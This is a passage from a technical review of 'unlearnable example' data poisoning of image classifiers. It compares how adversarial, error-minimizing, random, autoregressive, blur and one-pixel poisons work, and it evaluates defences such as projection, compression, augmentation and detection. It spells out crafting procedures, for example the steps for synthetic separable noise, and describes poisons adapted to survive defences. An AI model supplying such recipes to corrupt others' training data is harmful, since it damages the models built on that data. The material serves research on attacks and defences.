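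Ilyas and colleagues replied that this is still a way of learning features. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label other green pictures "frog", and a new network will learn the same association from them.

Fowl and colleagues tested the objection on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, by labelling each image with the CIFAR-10 crafting model's top prediction. A ResNet-18 trained on these images scored 30.19% on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.98% when trained on the relabelled poisons. Across five architectures, networks scored between 30% and 41% after training on the house numbers and between 74% and 79% after training on the relabelled poisons. Chance is 10%, so the networks did learn something from the labels, but they learned much more from the perturbed photographs.

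House numbers may be unusually poor material for this purpose, though. Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020), in *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, found that a CIFAR-10 network spreads them very unevenly over its ten classes, so a student trained on them gets few examples of some classes. A student trained on SVHN images labelled with the teacher's class probabilities reached 40.46% accuracy. Adding photographs from another dataset to even out the classes raised this to 64.90%, and randomly transforming the images as well raised it to 79.19%.

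Asano and Saeed (2021), in *The Augmented Image Prior*, trained a student using only transformed patches of a single picture. Given just the teacher's top class for each patch, the student reached 91.89% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A student can therefore learn most of a teacher's decision boundary from labels on more varied images, although labels on SVHN's house numbers were not enough.

Nakkiran's own experiment is a closer control because it changes only the kind of perturbation. It keeps the CIFAR-10 photographs, the budget of 8/255 and the rule that shifts each label to the next class. Ordinary PGD perturbations made the crafting model predict the shifted class 99.6% of the time and a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then made perturbations that pushed the crafting model towards the shifted class while pushing ten other networks towards the correct one. These succeeded 98.6%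 of the time on the crafting model but only 0.8% on a new network.

Nearly every label in both datasets agreed with the crafting model's prediction, but a network trained on the ordinary perturbations classified 23.7% of clean test images correctly, and one trained on the special perturbations only 2.5%. The labels alone therefore don't explain how useful each dataset was for training.

Renaming the labels, as before, turns these figures into poisoning results. With correct labels, the ordinary perturbations reduce accuracy to 40.4% and the special ones to 75.9%. The ordinary ones are a fairly weak poison by later standards, probably because Nakkiran used only ten PGD steps. They are still much stronger than the special ones, although both kinds fool the crafting model almost equally often. How well a perturbation works as a poison depends on whether it contains features that other networks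 also learn.

### Putting the perturbation on a different photograph

Relabelling changes few labels on images with error-minimizing noise, because the crafting model already assigns nearly all of them their original labels. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) used a different test in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*. They trained ResNet-18s on poisoned CIFAR-10 data, added the noise made for one held-out image to a photograph from another class, and checked whether the prediction matched the class of the noise or of the photograph. They also tested the networks on the noise alone.

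| Poison used in training | Clean images: accuracy (%) | Noise alone: accuracy (%) | Mixed images: prediction matches noise (%) | Mixed images: prediction matches photograph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing noise, per image | 10.00 | 99.98 | 99.91 | 0.00 |
| Error-minimizing noise, class-wise | 9.60 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.00 |
| Neural tangent attack | 10.10 | 99.98 | 99.80 | 0.06 |
| One random pattern per class | 10.46 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.00 |

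Across all seven poisons that Zhu and colleagues tested in this way, predictions matched the noise at least 99.53% of the time and the photograph at most 0.18% of the time. The results for noise alone show that the networks can make these predictions without a photograph. The mixed images show that the networks follow the noise when it conflicts with the photograph, so they are not classifying by visible content and using the noise only as a supplement. A network may still have learned useful features that the noise overrides, and other experiments recover some of them.

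Some of the patterns also remain recognizable under heavy random noise. When Zhu and colleagues added random noise up to four times the poison budget, the network trained on per-image error-minimizing noise still classified 89.38% of the noise patterns correctly. For the neural tangent attack, the figure was 15.24%. This does not make the error-minimizing patterns robust features, because random noise is much less harmful than a perturbation that an attacker chooses.

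The mixed-image test cannot show whether a pattern occurs in natural images. Under the non-robust-feature explanation, a network should also classify mixed images by the planted pattern, because it has learned to associate a natural feature with the wrong label. The random patterns in the last row of the table are unrelated to any photograph, yet they give the same results as error-minimizing noise. Accuracy on clean images is a better clue. It is close to 10% in every row, as expected if clean images lack the pattern, whereas adversarial poisons left a ResNet-18 at 7.19% in the same paper.

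Zhu and colleagues left adversarial poisons out of the mixed-image test but included them in a related one. They raised or lowered every pixel value in the training images by half the brightness range, which makes the photographs' own features much harder to use. They then tested the network on held-out images from the same dataset. With clean data, accuracy was 42.12% after raising the values and 49.08% after lowering them. With adversarial poisons, it was 99.20% and 99.96%. Networks trained on adversarial poisons therefore also rely heavily on the perturbations, so this reliance doesn't distinguish them from networks trained on shortcuts.

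*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) compares a network's internal responses to clean and unlearnable images at each layer. In networks trained from scratch, the responses become less alike with depth, and the effect of the perturbation grows steadily. In pretrained networks with frozen early layers, the responses stay similar throughout. The early layers suppress the perturbation, leaving little of it for the later layers to learn from. The growth with depth in networks trained from scratch suggests that training amplifies a small change in the pixels until it can dominate the prediction.

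### Matching and mismatching blurs

Researchers can also run these tests with a shortcut they know is artificial. *CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) generates a random filter for each class and blurs every image in that class with it. The filters do not depend on the images or on any trained network. This blurring changes images far more than most poisons do. *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (Kim and Sandoval-Segura, 2024) reports that the largest change to any pixel value in an image averages 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.03 for a budget of 8/255.

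Blurring removes detail, which might itself lower accuracy, so Sadasivan and colleagues also blurred every CIFAR-10 training image with one shared filter. A ResNet-18 trained on those images reached 90.47% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 94.66% when trained on clean data. Accuracy fell to 18.48% when each class had its own filter, so most of the damage comes from the link between filter and label. The network trained on class-wise blurs scored 99.91% on test images blurred with the filter for their correct class, and 2.53% when the filter was for another class.

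Kim and Sandoval-Segura repeated the comparison and added a third condition, a filter chosen at random for each test image. A network that relied only on the blur should score 100% with matching filters, 0% with mismatching ones and 10% with random ones. Their network scored 93.17%, 6.38% and 14.88%. The random condition adds little information. About one random filter in ten matches by chance, so a weighted average of the other two scores already gives 15%.

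They ran the same test on three other poisons. Two were noise patterns, one a coarse grid and the other produced by a sliding window. Networks trained on either one scored within half a point of what would be expected if they relied only on the pattern. The third poison changes a single pixel in each image, at a position and colour that depend on the class. Training on it gave scores of 86.33% with matching pixels, 0.86% with mismatching ones and 12.41% with random ones.

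The 6.38% for mismatching blurs is harder to interpret. The network may have used some of the photographs' content despite the misleading blur, or it may have confused one random filter with another and predicted the right class by accident.

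## Experiments with artificial patterns

The random blurs in *CUDA* lower accuracy about as much as error-minimizing noise does, so a poison may not need features found in natural data. Researchers have examined this by measuring how simple the perturbations of existing poisons are and by building patterns unrelated to photographs.

### Fitting a linear classifier to the perturbations

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixel values for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. With two classes, this amounts to comparing one weighted sum with a threshold. Data are linearly separable if some choice of weights and threshold classifies every example correctly.

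Suppose a poisoner changes two pixels in each image, adding (+3, −1) or (−1, +3) for cats and (−3, +1) or (+1, −3) for dogs. No threshold on either change alone separates the classes, but the two changes sum to +2 for every cat and −2 for every dog, so the perturbations are linearly separable.

Now suppose the perturbations are (+1, +1) or (−1, −1) for cats and (+1, −1) or (−1, +1) for dogs. The rule is still simple, since the two pixels change in the same direction for cats and in opposite directions for dogs. But for any choice of weights, the weighted sums of the two cat perturbations average zero, and so do those of the two dog perturbations, so no threshold can put all the cats on one side and all the dogs on the other.

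In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) separated the perturbations of several CIFAR-10 poisons from their images and gave each perturbation its image's label. A linear classifier fitted 100% of the perturbations from the auto-encoder, the neural tangent attack, error-minimizing noise and class-targeted adversarial poisoning. It fitted 91.5% of those from untargeted adversarial poisoning, but only 49.9% of the clean images. A two-layer network with 30 hidden units fitted at least 99.9% of every kind of perturbation.

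The crafting models all used ReLU, a common activation function that makes a network piecewise linear, and this might have caused the separability. Yu and colleagues replaced ReLU with tanh, a smooth function, for the adversarial and error-minimizing poisons, and the results hardly changed.

These scores come from the examples used to fit the classifier, which has about 30,000 weights and can memorise some of them. The much lower score on clean images suggests that memorisation explains little of the result. A larger limitation is that the test cannot show where a pattern comes from. Class-targeted perturbations are easy to separate because each class has a single target, but the relabelling experiments indicate that they can still consist of natural features.

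### Separable noise made from scratch

Yu and colleagues then built linearly separable noise directly, without using any images or training any network:

1. They take a hypercube with one dimension for each block of the final pattern, and assign each class a different corner.
2. For each training image, they draw a random point near its class's corner. If the sides of the cube are long enough, a linear classifier can separate the classes.
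3. They turn each coordinate of the point into a uniform block of 8 by 8 pixels and arrange the blocks into an image.
4. They crop the pattern to size, scale it down and add it to the photograph.

The scaling limits the pattern's overall Euclidean length so that the typical change is at most 6/255, though single pixels can change by more. After training on the altered images, a ResNet-18 had 13.54% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, a DenseNet-121 had 10.6% and a VGG-11 had 28.3%. Generating the patterns took less than three seconds, compared with about an hour for error-minimizing or adversarial noise on the same machine.

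Yu and colleagues conclude that synthetic noise is as powerful as optimised attacks. Their figures for error-minimizing noise and adversarial poisoning are identical to those in the original papers, so the comparison probably mixes results from different training routines. The comparison still shows that a strong poison doesn't require optimisation.

They also conclude that linear separability is sufficient for a poison to work, but one of their experiments contradicts this. When they drew a separate value for every pixel instead of every block, test accuracy stayed high under ordinary training with random crops and flips. A random crop shifts the image by a few pixels, which leaves large blocks mostly in place but misaligns a pattern that changes from one pixel to the next.

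### Random patterns and the networks that learn them

In 2021, Tao and colleagues used an even simpler poison. They drew one random pattern for each class, with every value between −8/255 and 8/255, and added it to all images of that class. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.62% to 10.12%. This poison worked despite random crops and flips, probably because the pattern was identical in every image of a class, whereas Yu and colleagues' noise varied.

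Not every network learns such a pattern. When Tao and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 0.5 in another experiment, the random patterns had no effect on a DenseNet-121. In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) tested random class patterns of length 1, about the length of Tao and colleagues' 8/255 noise. The DenseNet scored 9.96% and a ResNet-18 scored 18.45%, but a VGG-19 reached 81.98% and an EfficientNet 86.89%. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, reached 74.47%. Halving the length made the pattern harmless to the ResNet-18 as well, which scored 93.76%.

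For comparison, the same paper gives each class a grid of 16 uniformly coloured blocks, scaled to the same length of 1. With the grids, accuracy was 19.86% for the VGG-19, 16.94% for the EfficientNet and 25.49% for the vision transformer. Both poisons use one fixed pattern per class, so both sets of perturbations are linearly separable. The large differences in accuracy must come from how the noise is arranged in space, and coarse blocks seem much easier for these networks to learn than fine-grained noise.

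### Noise that is not linearly separable

The main poison in Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' 2022 paper gives each class a rule for generating noise instead of a fixed pattern. The rule is an autoregressive process, in which each new value is a weighted sum of earlier ones. In one dimension, a rule might average the previous two values, so a sequence that starts 4, 0 continues 2, 1, 1.5. A filter with the weights 0.5, 0.5 and −1 gives zero at every position in any sequence made by this rule, but generally not in sequences made by different rules.

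For images, a window of 3 by 3 pixels slides across the perturbation, and the first eight values in the window determine the ninth. Each class has its own set of eight weights for each colour channel. The first two rows and columns are random numbers that differ from image to image, and the poisoner discards them at the end. The perturbations within a class therefore look different but follow the same rule. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the weights of a three-layer convolutional network by hand, and it classified the perturbations perfectly.

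With a length of 1, these perturbations lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.62% to 11.75%. Across seven architectures, accuracy ranged from 9.24% to 19.66%, with the vision transformer least affected. At half that length, the perturbations still lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.28%. The same ten rules also worked on photographs of house numbers and on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, so the patterns can't depend on the features of a particular dataset.

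In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) used autoregressive perturbations to test whether a poison has to be linearly separable. They subtracted each clean image from its poisoned version, rescaled the differences to lie between 0 and 1, and fitted logistic regression to them for 500 steps. The regression fitted at least 99.93% of the perturbations from every other poison they tested, but only 39.58% of the autoregressive ones. The same procedure fitted 53.88% of clean CIFAR-10 images. A ResNet-18 trained on the autoregressive data reached 13.77% accuracy, so the poison worked even though its perturbations were harder to separate linearly than clean images.

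The two-pixel example helps explain this. The random starting values are as likely to be negative as positive, and reversing all their signs reverses the sign of the whole perturbation without breaking the rule. In every class, any weighted sum of the pixels is therefore as likely to be positive as negative, which gives a linear classifier little information for telling the classes apart. A convolutional network can detect whether neighbouring pixels follow the rule.

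Victims train on whole images rather than on perturbations alone, and some whole images were much harder to separate linearly than their perturbations. Logistic regression fitted 53.97% of the autoregressive images, almost the same share as for clean images in that test. It fitted 62.40% of the class-targeted adversarial images and only 31.48% of those from the neural tangent attack, although it had fitted both kinds of perturbation almost perfectly. Images with error-minimizing noise or with Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise were fully separable. A perturbation that is easy to classify by itself may therefore be hard for a linear classifier to detect in a photograph.

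*CUDA* also describes its noise as not linearly separable, but the evidence is a t-SNE plot, which arranges high-dimensional data in two dimensions so that similar points tend to be close together. Classes can overlap in such a plot and still be linearly separable in the original data, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out about a different poison. The autoregressive poison is a better counterexample because they tested its linear separability directly.

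### One pixel, a smaller blur and a linear crafting model

A pattern can also cover a very small area. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in every CIFAR-10 image, using the same position and colour for all images in a class. For each class, they tried all 1,024 positions with eight extreme colours, each channel fully on or fully off. They chose the combination that differed most from the original images, relative to how much that difference varied. The search took about 30 seconds. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.01% to 15.56%, and to 9.74% with three pixels changed per image.

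The change is large at that one point. Kim and Sandoval-Segura found that the largest change to any value in an image averaged 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, far above a budget of 8/255. However, the perturbation's Euclidean length averaged 1.07, less than the 1.49 they measured for error-minimizing noise.

Each blur filter in *CUDA* covers 3 by 3 pixels, with one randomly chosen weight set to 1 and the others drawn between 0 and 0.3. The blurs seem to work only when they change the images by a large amount. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) made a version that kept every change within 8/255. A ResNet-18 trained on it reached 87.45% accuracy, compared with 91.45% when trained on clean data.

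Liu and colleagues also propose a poison crafted with only a linear classifier, which they train on clean images. For each image, they look for a perturbation that the classifier assigns by itself to the correct class, and whose removal from the image leaves the classifier undecided among the classes. They then subtract the perturbation from the image. This removes the evidence a linear classifier uses for the correct class and leaves a reversed version of that evidence for the victim model to learn. On CIFAR-10, the method took 41 seconds and reduced a ResNet-18 to 12.77% test accuracy.

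| Pattern | What the images of a class share | ResNet-18 accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images (%) | Are the perturbations linearly separable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random class pattern | The same noise | 10.12 | Yes |
| Autoregressive noise | A rule linking neighbouring pixels | 11.75 | No |
| Linear crafting model | Reversed evidence for the class | 12.77 | Designed to be |
| Synthetic blocks | Similar coarse blocks | 13.54 | Yes |
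| One pixel | One position and colour | 15.56 | Yes |
| Random blur | The same filter | 18.48 | Not tested directly |

The scores come from different papers with different training routines, so small differences between rows mean little.

### Why networks learn the planted pattern

The photographs in a poisoned dataset still contain everything a network needs to classify clean images. One reason a network may not use this information is simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple ways of fitting the data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature. A feature needs one piece if all positive examples lie above a threshold and all negative examples below it, and four if the two classes alternate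 in five bands.

In artificial datasets with several features of varying complexity, the networks relied only on the simplest one, even when every feature could predict the label perfectly. This preference persisted when the simplest feature could reach only 95% accuracy and the more complex ones could reach 100%. A network may therefore rely on a planted pattern instead of the photograph's own features, even if the pattern predicts the label less reliably.

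Shah and colleagues also placed handwritten digits above CIFAR-10 photographs, always pairing the digit 0 with a car and the digit 1 with a truck. When Tao and colleagues repeated the experiment, a VGG-16 reached 99.9% accuracy on images with these pairings. Its accuracy fell to 49.1%, about chance for two classes, when they chose the digits at random. Modified adversarial training brought accuracy on the randomised images to 91.2%, so the photographs contained enough information to tell cars from trucks.

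In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues note that earlier demonstrations relied on partly synthetic data like this because it is hard to say what the features of natural images are. They give a rigorous definition of simplicity bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Poisoned photographs provide some evidence that the bias also applies when the simple pattern is faint and mixed into the image.

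Whether a pattern is simple depends on the model. Autoregressive noise is simple for a convolutional network, which applies small filters at every position, but not for a linear classifier. Tao and colleagues suggest that DenseNet-121 may have a weaker bias towards random patterns than other architectures, though they did not investigate this.

They also mention gradient starvation, in which features that a network learns early prevent it from learning others. This can happen even in a two-class linear classifier. Suppose a planted pattern is always +10 or −10, a natural feature is always +1 or −1, and the signs of both always match the label. The usual logistic loss is log(1 + e^−m), where the margin m is the label times the weighted sum of the two features. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the feature's value times 1/(1 + e^m), a factor that both weights share.

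If both weights start at zero, the pattern's weight grows ten times as fast and contributes 100 times as much to the margin. As the margin grows, the shared factor approaches zero and both weights almost stop growing. On clean images, which lack the pattern, only about 1% of the margin remains, so a little noise can overwhelm it. If the training images had lacked the pattern, the natural feature's weight would have kept growing until it produced a large margin.

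In practice, a planted pattern is faint in each image, so its effect on training must come from its consistency across images. It pushes the model's weights in a similar direction on every image of a class, while the effects of the photographs themselves partly cancel because the photographs differ.

Wu and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 and continued training it on the one-pixel data, which left it with poor accuracy on clean images. A network trained on clean data classifies 99.52% of the one-pixel training images correctly, so its loss on them should be small at the start. Starvation does not easily account for the drop in accuracy, because it explains why a network may never learn natural features, but not why it would lose those it has learned. Perhaps large training steps disturb the old features, and the pixel is then easier to learn than the photographs.

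Liu and colleagues propose that poisons work by making networks behave more like linear classifiers. They measure linearity by how far accuracy falls under a one-step adversarial attack, which is more effective when a network is nearly linear. With half the training images poisoned, all eight poisons they tested made accuracy fall further. But a network that relies on faint planted patterns should also be easier to attack, whether or not it is more linear, so this measure can't distinguish between the two explanations.

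### Natural features or new label codes

The experiments support two claims. The first is that poisons exploit features that networks already use on natural images. The evidence for this is strong for adversarial poisons, because a network trained on relabelled poisons can classify clean images. The second is that poisons add a signal that encodes the label and is absent from natural images. This is true by construction for random class patterns and autoregressive noise.

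Wu and colleagues added each image's error-minimizing noise to a different, randomly chosen photograph and labelled the result according to the noise. A ResNet-18 trained on clean data predicted these labels 9.97% of the time, which is chance level, while one trained on the poisoned data predicted them 48.97% of the time. The clean-trained network also scored slightly lower on photographs with their own noise added (94.00%) than on photographs without noise (99.96%). If the noise mainly strengthened features that this network uses, it should not have lowered the score.

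Adversarial perturbations affect clean-trained networks much more than error-minimizing noise does, as Nakkiran's experiment showed. Error-minimizing noise therefore seems closer to a new pattern that encodes the label, even though it is designed to make images easier to classify correctly.

Scores on clean images fit this division. None of the ResNet-18 scores in the table is below chance, unlike those for the strongest adversarial poisons. The poison made with a linear classifier is harder to place. It reverses evidence learned from natural images, and Liu and colleagues found that it works better when they first train the classifier on those images, but its score of 12.77% doesn't suggest systematic errors.

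The dispute is partly about the meaning of "non-robust". Tao and colleagues use the term for features that are predictive but "brittle or incomprehensible to humans", and they describe all five of their attacks, including the random class patterns, as injecting non-robust features. A random pattern does not meet Ilyas and colleagues' definition, because it does not predict the labels of natural images. It would qualify if the definition referred to the poisoned data, where the pattern does predict the label and an attacker with the same budget can erase it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, distinguish adversarial noise, which they describe as containing features that models actually use, from random and autoregressive noise, which they describe as synthetic.

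The broader definition covers both adversarial poisons and faint random patterns, but it no longer explains why adversarial poisons cause particular mistakes on clean images, since that explanation depends on the features being natural. It also doesn't cover the one-pixel poison. A change of 8/255 can't undo a pixel set to an extreme colour, so within that limit the pixel is a robust feature of the poisoned data, although it is useless on clean images. The idea of a shortcut covers all of these poisons, because each adds an easily learned pattern that stops predicting the correct label on clean data. But it can't be used to predict whether a network will guess or make systematic errors on that data.

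## Recovering useful features without full adversarial training

A network trained on poisoned data may have learned useful features even if its accuracy on clean images is low. An image classifier has many layers that turn an image into a list of features, and a last layer that computes a weighted sum of those features for each class. The earlier layers could learn good features from the photographs, but the network would still fail on clean images if its last layer relied on the planted pattern.

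### Retraining only the last layer

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks trained on poisoned data still learn useful features by replacing the networks' last layer. They trained networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 data and saved a copy after every epoch. For each copy, they froze everything before the last layer and fitted logistic regression to predict labels from the features of 5,000 clean training images, a tenth of the full set. They did the same with untrained networks for comparison, because even random features let a linear classifier beat chance.

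| Training data | ResNet-18 (%) | VGG-16 (%) | GoogLeNet (%) | Vision transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 35.97 | 35.69 | 48.08 | 37.40 |
| Class-targeted adversarial poison | 69.99 | 64.73 | 71.70 | 68.97 |
| Random class patterns | 66.79 | 72.08 | 62.19 | 55.58 |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.73 | 36.98 | 40.12 | 60.53 |
| Neural tangent attack | 57.12 | 56.03 | 61.24 | 60.53 |
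| One pixel | 47.70 | 39.63 | 52.02 | 56.04 |
| Error-minimizing noise, per image | 39.56 | 37.84 | 41.08 | 49.57 |
| Error-minimizing noise, class-wise | 34.09 | 30.47 | 36.32 | 44.90 |

Adversarial poisons left the most useful features overall. The ResNet-18 scored 7.96% on clean images with its original last layer and 69.99% with the new one. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, a new last layer gave 87.06%, compared with 32.05% for random features. The non-robust-feature explanation predicts this, because if the network has learned natural features under the wrong labels, a new last layer only has to attach them to the right ones.

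However, random class patterns did almost as well on the ResNet-18 and better on the VGG-16, although they contain no natural features. The ResNet-18's features kept improving throughout training with adversarial poisons, but with random patterns its accuracy on clean images peaked early and then fell to chance, and the good features came from copies of the network saved early in training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that the network first learns from the photographs and that the synthetic noise later corrupts what it has learned. Gradient starvation doesn't explain this, because it requires the network to learn the planted pattern first.

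Error-minimizing noise comes closest to being unlearnable. The ResNet-18 trained on the class-wise version learned features slightly worse than random ones. The vision transformer's features still beat random ones by at least 7.5 points on every poison, so how much a network learns depends on its architecture as well as the data.

These scores are somewhat inflated because each is the highest test accuracy among all the saved copies. Random features are also a weak baseline. Showing that the poisoned images are worth having would require comparing these scores with those of a whole network trained on the 5,000 clean images alone. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also note that every poisoned ResNet-18 had a lower test loss than the untrained one. This is weak evidence because the untrained network's loss was 2.379, worse than the 2.302 it would get by giving all ten classes equal probability.

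### Removing the most predictive directions

Retraining the last layer requires clean images. The second method in the same paper, orthogonal projection, needs only the poisoned ones. It relies on the fact that many planted patterns are linearly separable:

1. Fit logistic regression to the pixels of the poisoned images. This gives one list of 3,072 weights per class, one weight for each pixel value.
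2. Find a set of perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix Q, that span the same space as the ten lists.
3. Remove from each image x its component in that space:

$$x_r = x - QQ^{\top}x.$$

4. Train an ordinary network on the results.

With the one-pixel poison, for example, the regression puts most of its weight on the altered pixels, and the projection largely erases them. This raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 15.35% to 87.94%. The method also raised accuracy from 14.49% to 89.98% with class-wise error-minimizing noise and from 10.03% to 90.37% with random class patterns. Clean training images gave 94.37% without the projection and 90.16% with it, so the method recovered nearly all the accuracy it could. It requires training one additional linear classifier.

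The method fails when the pattern varies from image to image in a way a linear classifier can't detect. Accuracy rose only from 7.96% to 14.74% with adversarial poisons and didn't rise with autoregressive noise. In both cases the regression weights resembled those learned from clean images, so the projection removed parts of the photographs and left the poison.

Linear separability does not reliably predict when the projection will work. Images with per-image error-minimizing noise are fully separable, but the projection restored accuracy to only 65.17%. The noise probably predicts the label in many directions, and the projection removes only ten. Images from the neural tangent attack are much harder to separate, yet the projection raised accuracy from 40.78% to 82.21%, which surprised Sandoval-Segura and colleagues.

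The projection removes more of the image when there are more classes. On clean CIFAR-100 images, it removes 100 directions and lowers accuracy from 74.14% to 26.78%. On images with random class patterns added, accuracy after projection was 51.23%, higher than on clean images after the same projection. The regression seems to have picked out the planted patterns, so the projection left more of the photographs' own features in place. A trainer who applies the method without knowing whether a dataset is poisoned could therefore lower accuracy considerably.

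### Grayscale, JPEG and frequency filters

*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) reports that simple compression works against twelve poisons. Converting an image to grayscale removes differences between its colour channels. JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks, describes each as a sum of coarse and fine waves, and stores the fine ones least precisely. A third method reduces the number of brightness levels. The settings are severe, with a JPEG quality of 10 out of 100.

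*Learning the Unlearnable* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports that a ResNet-18 reached 94.78% accuracy when trained on clean images. Converting the training images to grayscale raised accuracy from 21.24% to 78.05% on error-minimizing noise, and JPEG compression raised it from 12.04% to 84.67% on autoregressive noise. JPEG compression also works well against adversarial poisons, but grayscale does little against them.

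The operation that works suggests where the shortcut lies. Error-minimizing noise seems to depend partly on slowly varying colour, and adversarial and autoregressive noise on fine detail. Error-minimizing and adversarial noise may differ because only adversarial noise comes from a fully trained network, which responds to fine texture.

Two findings complicate this reading. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) found that error-minimizing noise made with Fu and colleagues' code was notably resistant to grayscale, so colour dependence isn't a fixed property of the method. JPEG at quality 10 also doesn't isolate fine detail, because with the standard settings it rounds even a block's average brightness to steps of about 10 on the 0–255 scale, more than the usual poison budget of 8.

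A low-pass filter, which deletes all frequencies above a cutoff, gives a cleaner test. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *FUSE* that applying one to the training images badly weakened existing poisons, including Yu and colleagues' synthetic blocks. The blocks look coarse, but their sharp edges contain high frequencies.

Compression also discards information that a network could use. In *When Priors Backfire* (2026), a pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy after training on clean images ranged from 73.95% to 82.64%, depending on the JPEG quality.

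Poison designers have responded by spreading the signal. While crafting its perturbations, *FUSE* deletes a random band of frequencies at each step, so that the remaining bands must be effective on their own. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals. One is a class-targeted adversarial perturbation, concentrated in fine detail. The other shifts the brightness of the red, green and blue channels by different amounts for each class, a change coarse enough to survive JPEG compression. With both, average accuracy under seven defences was lower than with any of twelve earlier poisons. But similarity measures, rather than the usual pixel budget, limit the colour shift, so part of the advantage may come from larger changes to the images.

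The poison in *When Priors Backfire* kept accuracy near chance across a wide range of JPEG qualities. But *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) reports that compression restored accuracy to more than 80% on every poison it tested, including its own new one. Compression therefore still defends well against many poisons, though no longer against all of them.

### Undoing class-wise blurs

The blurs in *CUDA* weaken some frequencies more than others, in proportions that depend on the class, so they need a different treatment from patterns added to the image. Kim and Sandoval-Segura sharpened the blurred images and filtered their frequencies, which recovered more accuracy than adversarial training did. COIN, a later defence described by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, applies random matrix transformations to the images. Distorting each image differently makes its blur a less reliable sign of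 its class. Both results fit the earlier evidence that networks trained on these data rely mainly on the blur. However, COIN targets this family of poisons, so a trainer would first have to recognise that the images had been poisoned this way.

### Choosing the hardest of several augmentations

Data augmentation shows a network randomly altered versions of its training images. Common forms do little against most poisons, but Qin and colleagues' method, UEraser, combines three strong ones. The first distorts brightness with a random, cloud-like pattern, the second applies a random operation such as a rotation or crop, and the third shuffles the colour channels. UEraser makes five random versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss:

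$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{T\in\mathcal{A}}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(T(x)),y)\Big].$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of augmentations, and taking the worst of five samples approximates the maximum. The objective resembles that of adversarial training, but the changes to the image can be far larger than 8/255 as long as they preserve its meaning. After an initial period, training continues with one randomly augmented version of each image.

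On error-minimizing noise, accuracy rose from 21.24% to 93.38%, close to the 94.78% for standard training on clean images. Using the worst of five versions of each image throughout 300 epochs raised it to 95.24%. This takes about as much computation as adversarial training with five attack steps, though the five versions can run in parallel. A variant that needs less computation, using one random version per image throughout, reached 90.78%.

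The combination matters more than any single augmentation. Random operations alone gave 48.81% and brightness distortion alone 29.48%. Brightness distortion with channel shuffling gave 62.17%, and all three gave 90.78%. Error-minimizing noise evidently doesn't depend on colour alone. Its signal seems to be redundant, so a network can still learn it from position or brightness when the colours are unreliable.

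Qin and colleagues also tested adaptive poisons, applying UEraser's own augmentations while crafting the noise. The best of these poisons lowered UEraser's accuracy only to 89.07%. Crafting the noise against all three augmentations also made it weaker against undefended networks, which scored 44.26%. The poisoner apparently can't find a faint pattern that survives all the augmentations and is still easy to learn.

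They did not test adversarial poisons. When Zhu and colleagues did, UEraser reached only 47.46%.

### Detecting and disrupting poisons with small networks

A trainer who splits a poisoned dataset into training and validation images will see high accuracy on both, because both contain the planted pattern. Zhu and colleagues detect the poison by checking whether the data are suspiciously easy to learn. They train a linear classifier or a two-layer network on the dataset and flag it as poisoned if training accuracy exceeds 70%.

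On clean CIFAR-10, the linear classifier reached 46.53% and the two-layer network 57.33%. They reached 82.48% and 97.52% with adversarial poisons, and both exceeded 99% with per-image error-minimizing noise. On CIFAR-100, the linear classifier missed adversarial poisons, reaching only 37.41%, while the two-layer network reached 83.34%. The second test uses the large brightness shifts described earlier, which planted patterns survive but photographs mostly don't.

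Both tests apply to a whole dataset and cannot identify individual poisoned images. The brightness test still detected five kinds of poison when they covered 60% of the images, but at 40% it missed three. Strong augmentation makes the poison hard to detect with the small networks. A two-layer network reached 27.28% on error-minimizing noise and 27.41% on clean data.

Zhu and colleagues turned this last result into a defence. They adversarially train only the two-layer network, use PGD against it to compute one fixed noise pattern for each image, and add that noise to the poisoned images. They then train a ResNet-18 on the resulting images with strong crops, colour changes and random grayscale. Generating the noise this way is more than three times as fast as with a ResNet-18. On images poisoned with error-minimizing noise, accuracy stayed at 10.72% with the added noise alone, but reached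 75.62% with the augmentation alone and 88.01% with both.

They compared the defences on the same poisons:

| Poison on CIFAR-10 | No defence (%) | Compression (%) | UEraser (%) | Small-network noise plus augmentation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse class-wise grid | 19.86 | 67.11 | 82.66 | 93.51 |
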